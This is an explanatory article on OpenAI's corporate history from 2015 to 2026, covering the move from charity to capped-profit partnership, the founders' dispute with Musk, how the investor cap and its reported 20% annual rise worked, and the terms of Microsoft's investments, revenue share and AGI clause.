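# OpenAI's capped-profit structure and the growth of commercial pressure, 2019 to 2026

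## OpenAI's mission and why a charity sought investors

OpenAI is an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it as a charity in December 2015. That charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls OpenAI, but beneath it there is now a company with shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the October 2025 reorganisation left the foundation with 26% of the shares, Microsoft with about 27%, and current and former staff and other investors with the remaining 47%.

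OpenAI's launch announcement (2015) described a research organisation working for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The founders had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to do most of the work people do, according to a January 2026 court order reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*. The order sets out the largely undisputed facts behind Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. A jury rejected that suit in May 2026 as too late, without ruling on its merits (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

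The announcement also said that the backers, among them Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, had "committed $1 billion". The figure was at least partly for effect. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk urged a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give.

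The charity received about $130.5 million in gifts from 2016 to 2019, more than Altman and Brockman had first hoped for but only 13% of what they announced. Its tax returns, collected on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, report $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018 and $33.6 million in 2019. Two donors supplied around half of the total. Musk gave roughly $38 million by the court's account, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) records a grant of $30 million over three years.

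### What a charity can offer the people who fund it

A charity may run a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus out to owners. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, Professor Dammann of the University of Texas calls this rule the "non-distribution constraint". Professor Dorff of UCLA adds in the same article that a charity's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose. The directors must therefore serve the charity's stated mission, and no donor can demand that they protect a donation or return it with a profit.

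OpenAI paid well from the start (Sutskever earned $1.9 million in 2016), but it could not offer equity, a share in a company's ownership that carries a claim on its future profits and value. Two legal forms that can offer investors such a claim recur in OpenAI's history. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners invest money and share the profits without managing it. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects.

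A charity can own and control a business of either kind. OpenAI did this in March 2019, when it created OpenAI LP, a partnership with a limit on what investors could earn, and began calling the original charity OpenAI Nonprofit.

### Computing on a scale that gifts did not cover

The founders argued that OpenAI needed investors because computing was expensive. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, over many passes through data. They do most of the arithmetic this requires on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once.

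In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why a competitive AI laboratory needed more computing power than before, in an email that OpenAI (2024) released during its dispute with Musk. A big cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments but not finish one large experiment faster, so a university group could keep up with Google. Now researchers could use hundreds of GPUs for a single experiment, a hundred times larger than one machine could manage in similar time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had grown ten- to a hundredfold.

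A month later he said that OpenAI had 600 GPUs and should get 5,000 as soon as possible. Buying them would cost at most $12 million, and running them would cost another $5–6 million over the next year. He estimated that Google's main AI research group had around 100,000. He said spending would then have to rise exponentially each year, though he thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

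A charity that took in $33 million that year could afford the 5,000 GPUs but not the $10 billion, which is more than 75 times everything donors gave from 2016 to 2019. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes at length from Brockman's private notes of November 2017. In them, he estimated that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and wrote that, for the moment, more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster". So the founders were looking for investors before they needed the money, based on a forecast of where research was going.

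Money was tight by the end of 2018. OpenAI Nonprofit spent $51.5 million that year, slightly more than it raised, and finished with net assets of $2.2 million. Yet Altman told Musk that December that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". That is hard to reconcile with the nonprofit's tax return unless he was counting on money still to come.

Brockman had sought donations. In January 2018 he told Musk that wealthy people had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and other backers were willing to invest billions for a return but not to donate them. When it announced the partnership, OpenAI (2019) expected to spend billions of dollars "in upcoming years" on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Most of this evidence became public through OpenAI, which chose what to release while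 fighting Musk in court. But the emails were written at the time, and Musk described a similar scale of funding in his own messages.

### The founders' dispute, 2017 to 2018

By July 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company. In an email to Musk on 21 July, Brockman outlined a plan: a research charity until the end of the year, a for-profit for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at a date he left blank. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat leading players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step.

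They fell out over who would control the company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the equity and to be chief executive. In an email of 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. Within days his wealth manager had registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan could leave Musk with absolute control over AGI. They had doubts about Altman too, and told him they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return "2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that "discussions are over." He told them they could either go off on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would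 provide no more funding until they committed to stay.

Altman and Brockman then assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. Brockman's private notes from this period became the most quoted evidence in the lawsuit. In September he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit with a social purpose, and that if they professed commitment to the nonprofit and changed course three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replied in 2026 that the full notes show two men considering terms from Musk that they never accepted, and willing to stay in a charity if it could raise enough money. Both readings fit the notes, which contain both the need for capital and the wish to become rich but don't establish which mattered more.

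Musk next proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". The others refused. They also considered raising $10 billion by selling a digital currency, but dropped the idea. On 31 January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and on 20 February he left the board. OpenAI (2018) publicly attributed his departure to a possible conflict with Tesla's own AI work and did not mention the quarrel. That December he wrote again that even several hundred million dollars would be too little: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI announced its partnership eleven weeks later.

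### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018, after Musk had left and before investors arrived, OpenAI published a Charter setting out how it would pursue its mission. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so. It said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a fiduciary duty being an obligation to put another's interests before one's own. It also said it would need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders.

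The most unusual passage is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI named nobody to judge whether a rival shared its values or to estimate the rival's chances, so the promise depended on OpenAI's own judgment of both.

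Another commitment in the Charter is in tension with this one. OpenAI held that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. If that premise is right, the mission itself is a reason to raise as much money as the leading laboratories are spending.

OpenAI continued to cite the promise for years. In 2019 it told investors that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if they received nothing, and its *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the clause as one way it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The new list in Altman's (2026) *Our principles* omits the promise. Altman instead expected that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its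 principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may be right, but OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the clause, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026.

The mission statement in the charity's tax returns has also changed. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, noted the removal of the word "safely". In OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023, the goal was still to "responsibly deploy safe AI technology"; in OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)*, the mission is only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This wording is almost identical to the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, so the edit alone is weak evidence that OpenAI's aims changed.

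### Testing a model before release

In November 2015, before OpenAI had anything to release, Altman proposed to Musk a bylaw that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

Developers now start with automated tests of what a new model can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Specialists inside and outside the company then try to provoke harmful behaviour, which is called red-teaming. The developer adds safeguards, such as further training to refuse dangerous requests or filters that block them, and tests again, because a fix can fail or create a new fault. Finally, someone with authority decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company usually publishes the results in a document called a system card. This process takes time, and a company that depends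 on sales has a reason to shorten it.

Developers cannot test for everything that millions of users will try, and OpenAI has long favoured what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step and learning from their use. Altman traces the idea to GPT-2, a 2019 text-generating model whose weights OpenAI at first hesitated to publish. He now calls the worry behind that hesitation misplaced.

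### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

The dollar amounts and details of corporate structure below come mainly from the court order, the tax returns and OpenAI's announcements. The 2026 valuation comes from AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

| Date | Structure | Money | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Founders launch OpenAI as a charity | Backers pledge $1 billion | |
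| 2016–2018 | Musk leaves the board (February 2018); Charter (April 2018) | Gifts of $96.9 million over three years | Dota 2 program (2017) |
| 2019 | OpenAI LP, under the charity's control (March) | Gifts of $33.6 million; Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion (July) | GPT-2 |
| 2020 | | | GPT-3 |
| March 2021 | | Microsoft invests $2 billion | |
| November 2022 | | | ChatGPT |
| 2023 | OpenAI Global, LLC replaces OpenAI LP as the vehicle for investors; board dismisses Altman, who returns within days (November) | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion (January) | GPT-4 |
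| Late 2024 | OpenAI announces a plan to turn the for-profit into a PBC | Microsoft invests $750 million | |
| October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC | Foundation's 26% stake worth about $130 billion | GPT-5 (August) |
| May 2026 | Court dismisses Musk's suit | Valuation of $852 billion | |

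## The 2019 partnership and its limit on investors' returns

OpenAI announced OpenAI LP on 11 March 2019. The partnership employed about 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn a return only up to an agreed limit, and anything above that limit would go to OpenAI Nonprofit. Altman later told the journalist Ezra Klein, in *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power* (2021), that OpenAI had first tried to get public funding and found "no interest".

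### Control by the nonprofit

OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. Investors could not vote out the nonprofit's directors because its bylaws let a majority of the board add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* (2023).

As a charity, the nonprofit had to get fair value for what it contributed to the partnership. According to OpenAI's tax filing for 2020, the nonprofit contributed a licence, had it independently appraised, and received a partnership interest of matching value. A majority of its independent directors approved the exchange.

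OpenAI LP's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Investors had therefore already accepted the loss if the board held back a profitable model it thought was dangerous. The agreement protected directors who did this, but it couldn't ensure that they would.

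Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, which meant at most three of the eight on the board in March 2019. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including any payout to investors and staff.

These rules did not cover some conflicts of interest. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were employees as well as directors, and an employee without equity could still vote on matters that affected his job. Altman had told Musk in an August 2018 email that he did not plan to take equity because he liked being "completely unconflicted", though he might want some if OpenAI built something valuable that was not AGI. The email is among the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The charitable foundation of another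 director, Reid Hoffman, was one of the first investors. OpenAI did not explain whether the foundation's investment counted as Hoffman's own stake, or who would decide that a vote involved a conflict.

### The warning to investors

OpenAI put a warning to investors in a large purple box at the top of its investment papers. In the draft terms that Altman sent Musk in August 2018, OpenAI warned that investors could lose all their money, that it would be wise to see an investment "in the spirit of a donation", and that it would be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The draft also said that OpenAI might never make a profit, was not obliged to make one, and could put all its cash back into research. The directors owed duties only to the nonprofit. OpenAI kept the donation warning in the final partnership agreement and in the agreement for OpenAI Global, LLC, which later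 replaced the partnership.

Altman thought the warning settled what returns investors could expect. In an email about the draft, he wrote that investors were clear "they should never expect a profit", Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial for The Verge. Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, read the same terms, called them a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it would be hard to argue that the investors were not focused on their return.

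Birchall's reading fits better with what happened later. The Economist's *Smart money* (2023) describes what OpenAI distributed as "profit-participation units", claims on future profits that carry no ownership rights. Holders could sell these units much like shares, and OpenAI had already given early employees several chances to do so. An investor could make money without OpenAI paying out a profit, provided someone else would pay more for the claim. According to The Economist, OpenAI's right to reinvest everything would last until its board decided that it had achieved AGI. That right protected OpenAI from demands for cash but didn't stop investors from wanting the company to grow.

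### How the cap worked

Suppose an investor puts in a sum *I*, agrees a multiple *c* with OpenAI, and has a share *s* of the total profit *P* that OpenAI pays out over the years. Leaving aside the payout order, which belongs with Microsoft's contracts, the investor receives

the lesser of *s* × *P* and *c* × *I*.

If *s* × *P* is the larger amount, the difference goes to the nonprofit.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated on the day of the announcement that someone who invested $10 million would stop earning at $1 billion. The table shows the result if that investor has an illustrative 1% share of profits.

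| Total profit paid out | 1% of it | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap takes effect when *s* × *P* equals *c* × *I*, so at a total profit of *c* × (*I* ÷ *s*). Here, *I* ÷ *s* is the company's valuation when the investor bought in. For example, paying $10 million for 1% implies a valuation of $1 billion. According to the investment-research firm Sacra, Hoffman and the venture-capital firm Khosla Ventures invested at a valuation of $1 billion. At that valuation, OpenAI would have had to pay out $100 billion before the first-round cap reduced anyone's return, and more once new investors diluted the early ones' shares.

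### Later caps, and the reported rise of 20% a year

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected the multiple to fall as it made progress and the risk shrank. In 2021 Altman told Klein that it had come down with every round and was in "single digits now". OpenAI did not publish the individual caps. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn 2019) reports that the company declined to tell Fortune what Microsoft's cap was. Business 2 Community later put it at 20 times.

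A lower multiple could still allow more profit before the cap took effect, because later investors bought in at higher valuations. In October 2022 Musk complained to Altman about a reported valuation of $20 billion. At that price, a cap of nine times would take effect only after $180 billion of profit, compared with $100 billion for the first round. Advisor Perspectives (2025) similarly found it hard to picture the Japanese investor SoftBank making 100 times the $30 billion it was then investing, or $3 trillion.

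OpenAI reserved the right in 2019 to "update our implementation as the world changes", but in 2021 Altman spoke as if the terms were final. He told Klein that OpenAI had already settled how public ownership would work once returns passed certain thresholds: "The ink is dry on that." By 2023 OpenAI was reportedly using its right to change the terms. In September of that year The Economist wrote that OpenAI had loosened the cap to one based on an annual rate of return, to attract investors, and would not confirm the rate. In November it reported that the 100-times cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. An online forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, notes that the technology publication The Information had reported the same increase and that OpenAI had not acknowledged it. The change is probable but not certain, because two outlets reported it but no contract has been published. It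 is also unclear whether the change covered the lower caps of later investors.

The 20% annual increase is a large concession because it compounds. After *n* increases the cap is 100 × 1.2ⁿ times the original investment, or about 249 times after five years, 619 after ten and 3,834 after twenty. After ten years, the investor with $10 million could receive up to $6.2 billion instead of $1 billion. If OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion by then, the nonprofit's part of that investor's 1% would fall from $9 billion to $3.8 billion.

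There is still a reasonable case for a rising cap. Under a fixed cap, investors near the limit gain nothing by waiting, so they have a reason to press for early payouts. To an investor who wants a 20% annual return, $1 billion received in ten years is worth about $162 million today. A cap that grows 20% a year compensates investors for the delay, which matters if OpenAI can keep its profits for as long as it likes. However, the increases reduced the nonprofit's potential share of those profits. The October 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares before the increases had much time to accumulate.

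### Was 100 times a real limit?

From the start, TechCrunch suggested that the structure might be "limited" in name only, and that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment would have allowed huge returns without making them practically unlimited. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk made a similar distinction at the 2026 trial, accepting capped investment in a charity's subsidiary unless the limits were so high that they might as well not exist.

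One of OpenAI's two replies was that a cap of 100 times was "commensurate with the risks in front of us". If an investor expects a company either to reach its cap or to fail completely, the investor breaks even at a 1% chance of success with a 100-times cap, but needs a 10% chance with a 10-times cap. Investors who thought AGI was unlikely might well have refused a 10-times cap, though OpenAI released no evidence that it had tried offering one.

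The other reply was that OpenAI expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. The company told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap. Altman thought the cap would be "somewhat trivial to hit" for a company with a powerful AI.

This answers TechCrunch only if OpenAI builds AGI and earns from it on that scale. If OpenAI had instead become a very successful software company with $50 billion of lifetime profit to distribute, first-round investors would have kept everything their shares earned. The promise that most of the value would go to humanity in effect applied only to the AGI outcome.

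Sacra calculated that early backers had made 86 times their money on paper when OpenAI planned a share sale at a valuation of $86 billion. The figure is too high, because it ignores dilution and treats a capped claim as an ordinary share. Nobody would pay $86 today for a right to at most $100 at some unknown date, unless they expected the cap to rise. Still, reaching the cap no longer seemed far-fetched. In *Will OpenAI reach its profit cap for the first round of investors* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 73 forecasters put the chance of this happening by 2035 at 50%.

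### What the cap did to incentives

Altman told Klein that OpenAI had been "very nervous about" the incentive for unlimited profit. He had seen well-meaning people do strange things to make a number go up, and thought this especially dangerous with very powerful AI. The cap addresses that worry by removing investors' financial reason to take risks for returns above it.

Suppose the first-round investor is entitled to 1% of profits, up to $1 billion, and OpenAI can either follow a cautious plan that is sure to make $80 billion in total profit or race ahead with a 10% chance of $2 trillion and a 90% chance of nothing. Without the cap, the cautious plan is worth $800 million to the investor and racing is worth $2 billion on average, so the investor favours racing. With the cap, racing pays the investor at most $1 billion and $100 million on average, so the investor favours the cautious plan,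 which is still worth $800 million, or eight times as much.

This is a winner-take-all market, in which people expect the leading developer to capture most of the value and a small chance of coming first seems worth almost any risk. Altman described the cap in these terms in May 2025, when he explained why OpenAI would drop it. He wrote that the structure had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not with many great AGI companies. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* pointed out that if competition had put enormous profits out of reach, the caps would never take effect and investors would have had little reason to mind them. But some investors wanted no limit on their returns, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Wccftech's *OpenAI Considering Removing Cap On Profits For Investors*.

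The cap affects an investor's incentives much less when the sums are smaller. Suppose the cautious plan brings in $5 billion and the race offers a 10% chance of $100 billion. The investor's 1% is worth $50 million under the cautious plan and an average of $100 million under the race, with or without the cap, because even at $100 billion the investor's return would only just reach it. A first-round investor therefore had the same reason as an ordinary shareholder to want more sales, faster growth and earlier releases until OpenAI's profits far exceeded anything it could earn in the near future. Almost all the pressure from product revenue arises before profits reach that level.

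The cap did not limit how much OpenAI itself could earn. Profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which could always find charitable uses for more money. The nonprofit's directors answered to no investors and were free to decide that OpenAI had earned enough, but the cap did not require them to stop seeking more.

Altman acknowledged that developers would still have an incentive to race each other as they came close to very powerful systems, and this was the incentive that worried him most for the entire field. He thought they would have to form a coalition to stop themselves "from racing when safety is in the balance". Limiting the returns of OpenAI's investors could not prevent a race by itself, because Google's shareholders had no cap and OpenAI's own researchers could want to be first for reasons other than money.

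### Technology before products

In 2019 OpenAI was also protected from commercial pressure because it had little to sell. OpenAI said in the announcement that it could build the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI".

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then at Tesla, wrote to Musk that a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract a lot of investment, but that building a product from scratch would take focus away from research and investors might push in the wrong directions. OpenAI's plans were more commercial than the announcement suggested. The draft terms of August 2018 already included a summary of planned revenue and of ways to commercialise the technology.

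In July 2019, four months after the announcement, OpenAI agreed that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for commercialising technology that fell short of AGI. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. He said the licences were meant to pay for building AGI. In 2021, when thousands of developers were using GPT-3, Altman still told Klein that OpenAI did not want to divert its attention to making products, and would leave those to the companies that built on its models.

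## Microsoft's money and what its contracts required

Microsoft paid for much of the development of OpenAI's models and sold products built on them. It agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019, up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. In return it received licences to OpenAI's technology, a claim on future profits and a very large customer for Azure, its cloud-computing service.

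Much of the evidence about these deals comes from emails, memos and testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that they are a partial record, chosen to support his claims.

### Microsoft's early doubts

At first Microsoft treated OpenAI as a prestigious cloud customer. In 2016 it agreed to donate $50 million of computing over three years, and OpenAI moved its research from Amazon's cloud to Azure. A year later OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest GPUs for its Dota 2 project. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, thought the publicity would help Azure but wrote, "I won't take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI went to Google instead.

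Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, complained in January 2018 that Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware, with "no real learning/feedback cycle back to our work". According to PC Gamer, OpenAI had been asking for another $35–50 million in Azure credits. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". In return for cheap computing, both men wanted something Microsoft could learn from or sell, rather than just publicity. A licence could provide that, unlike a donation.

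### The first $1 billion, 2019

They changed their minds because they feared Google. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella copied in the finance chief, Amy Hood, and replied that this was "why I want us to do this" (Confino, 2024). Gates opposed the deal and, according to Nadella's deposition, wanted Microsoft to build its own AI.

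That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the investment. In their confidential memo, which GeekWire describes, Scott warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that a programme of its own would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose demands would teach Microsoft what infrastructure to build. This would address Nadella's complaint of the year before, because Microsoft would learn from the computing it supplied.

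Microsoft's $1 billion went to OpenAI LP rather than to the charity, according to Fortune (2019). Kahn described it as cash, some of which OpenAI would probably spend on Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also got a commercial licence, the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, and an option to invest another $1 billion. Within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to that model in 2020.

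OpenAI presented the deal as a way to avoid making products. Its announcement said that building a product "would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI would instead license some "pre-AGI technologies" and let Microsoft sell them. This spared OpenAI from building a sales force, but a licence was worth little to Microsoft unless OpenAI made models that customers would pay for. Former employees told Kahn (2023, *Who’s getting the better deal in Microsoft’s $10 billion tie-up*) that even this first investment pushed OpenAI towards commercial products and helped focus it on large language models at the expense of other research.

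### What Microsoft could and could not control

Brockman said in 2019 that Microsoft had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not used it. Its formal power came from the partnership agreement, which required limited partners who had contributed most of the capital to approve "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, mergers and dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the capital, so it could block any of these decisions by itself.

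Microsoft could use this power only to refuse, not to order a product, make OpenAI license a particular model or choose the chief executive. The nonprofit's board did not consult Microsoft before dismissing Altman in November 2023, although in Fortune's assessment (2023) Microsoft had far more leverage over what followed than any other backer. Microsoft later had an observer on the board, but gave up that role in July 2024 while regulators in Europe and the United States were questioning its influence, according to Fortune (2024).

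The profit cap did not restrain Microsoft much either. Hood wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make its real money from Azure. The cap limited what Microsoft could earn as an investor but not what it could charge OpenAI for computing, so Microsoft still gained whenever OpenAI trained a bigger model or served more users.

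### The investments of 2021 and 2023

During negotiations in February 2021, Altman told Microsoft's team that he hoped to earn them "a bunch of money" as fast as OpenAI could. The companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion in March and did not disclose it until January 2023.

OpenAI's revenue became part of the case for Microsoft's next investment. Mira Murati, who then ran OpenAI's applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed OpenAI to reach that goal to justify investing up to $10 billion more. Murati testified that Altman told her the goal was important "to receive Microsoft's continued investments". OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation and building a business for corporate customers.

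OpenAI seems to have missed the target. Its 2022 revenue was less than $30 million, according to documents that Kahn saw. Microsoft invested anyway, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. So the target was not a strict condition, unless it covered a longer period than Murati's notes suggest. It still influenced what OpenAI did that year, because staff believed their funding depended on it.

Microsoft had its own reasons to worry about the relationship. In the 1980s IBM had built its personal computer around Microsoft's operating system, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. In April 2022 Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. According to GeekWire, he testified in May 2026 that investing was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so it had to take scarce computing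 away from its own AI teams. He wanted access to OpenAI's intellectual property in return.

The $10 billion deal of January 2023 valued OpenAI at close to $29 billion. Two people familiar with it told Fortune (2023) that Microsoft would provide much of the value as Azure computing. The companies did not publish the schedule or the split between cash and computing. Azure remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI's research needed computing most, but taking payment in that form made OpenAI more dependent on a supplier whose main interest was selling the results.

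### The payout order

According to the documents Fortune saw, OpenAI's profits would first repay the earliest investors' original investment. Microsoft would then receive 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and 49% after that until it had made a further $92 billion. Microsoft's stake would then revert to the nonprofit.

Suppose OpenAI has repaid its earliest investors but not Microsoft, and pays out $20 billion of profit in one year. Microsoft receives 75% of the first $17.33 billion, which repays its $13 billion investment, and 49% of the remaining $2.67 billion.

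| Stage | Profit divided | To Microsoft | To everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% until Microsoft recovers $13 billion | $17.33 billion | $13.00 billion | $4.33 billion |
| 49% of the rest | $2.67 billion | $1.31 billion | $1.36 billion |
| Total | $20.00 billion | $14.31 billion | $5.69 billion |

Profits on that scale were a long way off. Kahn imagined OpenAI earning $350 million in 2024, of which Microsoft would have taken about $262 million. At that rate, Microsoft would have needed about 50 years to recover its investment. Even if profits doubled every year, which he thought hugely optimistic, he estimated that OpenAI would need a decade to pay everything it owed.

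Under these terms, Microsoft could receive up to $105 billion and other investors up to $150 billion, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI might therefore have to pay out $255 billion before its investors' claims ended.

The trial confirmed part of this. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected in a January 2023 memo to the company's board that its $13 billion investment would return $92 billion, or about seven times the money. The figure matches the maximum profit that Kahn had reported, so it looks more like the cap than a forecast. A footnote provided for a 20% annual increase from 2025, and four such increases would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion. This makes the earlier reports of a rising cap much more credible, at least for Microsoft. The testimony about the memo did not cover the 75% and 49% shares, which still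 rest on the documents Fortune saw.

The payout order gave Microsoft a reason to want OpenAI to profit, but no way to force it to. OpenAI could keep reinvesting, and the documents projected a loss of $544 million for 2022. OpenAI probably never distributed any profit in this order before it replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares in October 2025.

### The revenue share

OpenAI also paid Microsoft a fraction of its revenue, whether or not it made a profit. TechCrunch has put that fraction at 20%, though neither company has publicly confirmed it, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* reports payments of $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.8 million in the first nine months of 2025. A source told TechCrunch that these figures are net of the royalties Microsoft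 owed OpenAI on Bing and on its own sales of OpenAI's models.

The revenue share probably pushed OpenAI towards products more steadily than any other contract term before 2025. Microsoft received part of the revenue from every sale, even when OpenAI lost money on it, so OpenAI had to sell more to pay for the same research. At a 20% share, OpenAI needed $1.25 billion of revenue to keep $1 billion.

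Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion of direct revenue from the partnership by March 2025, less than the $13 billion it had agreed to invest. The Information counted more than $30 billion from 2023 to 2025, using a broader measure that included sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Both figures are revenue before costs. Wetter put Microsoft's total OpenAI-related spending, including data centres and hosting, at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026.

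### The AGI clause

The 2019 licence covered only technology short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that decision would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Willison writes that Microsoft would also have lost all its commercial rights to OpenAI's existing technology. The narrower reading fits the 2019 announcement better, because in it OpenAI offered Microsoft "pre-AGI technologies" and did not say that Microsoft would have to give them back.

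In this early form, the clause let the board keep OpenAI's most powerful system off the market without Microsoft's consent, however much Microsoft had spent on it. But the Charter defined AGI without including a test for whether a system met the definition. Microsoft had a reason to want AGI declared late, and OpenAI could threaten to declare it early in negotiations.

The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test for AGI. The Information reported in December 2024, from documents OpenAI had given investors, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which totaled about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this test as adding to the Charter's idea of outperforming humans, not replacing it.

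The report is plausible, since $100 billion is close to the $105 billion that Kahn calculated for Microsoft alone. But the companies have not published the contract. In a joint statement in February 2026, they confirmed only that it contained a definition of AGI and that the definition had not changed.

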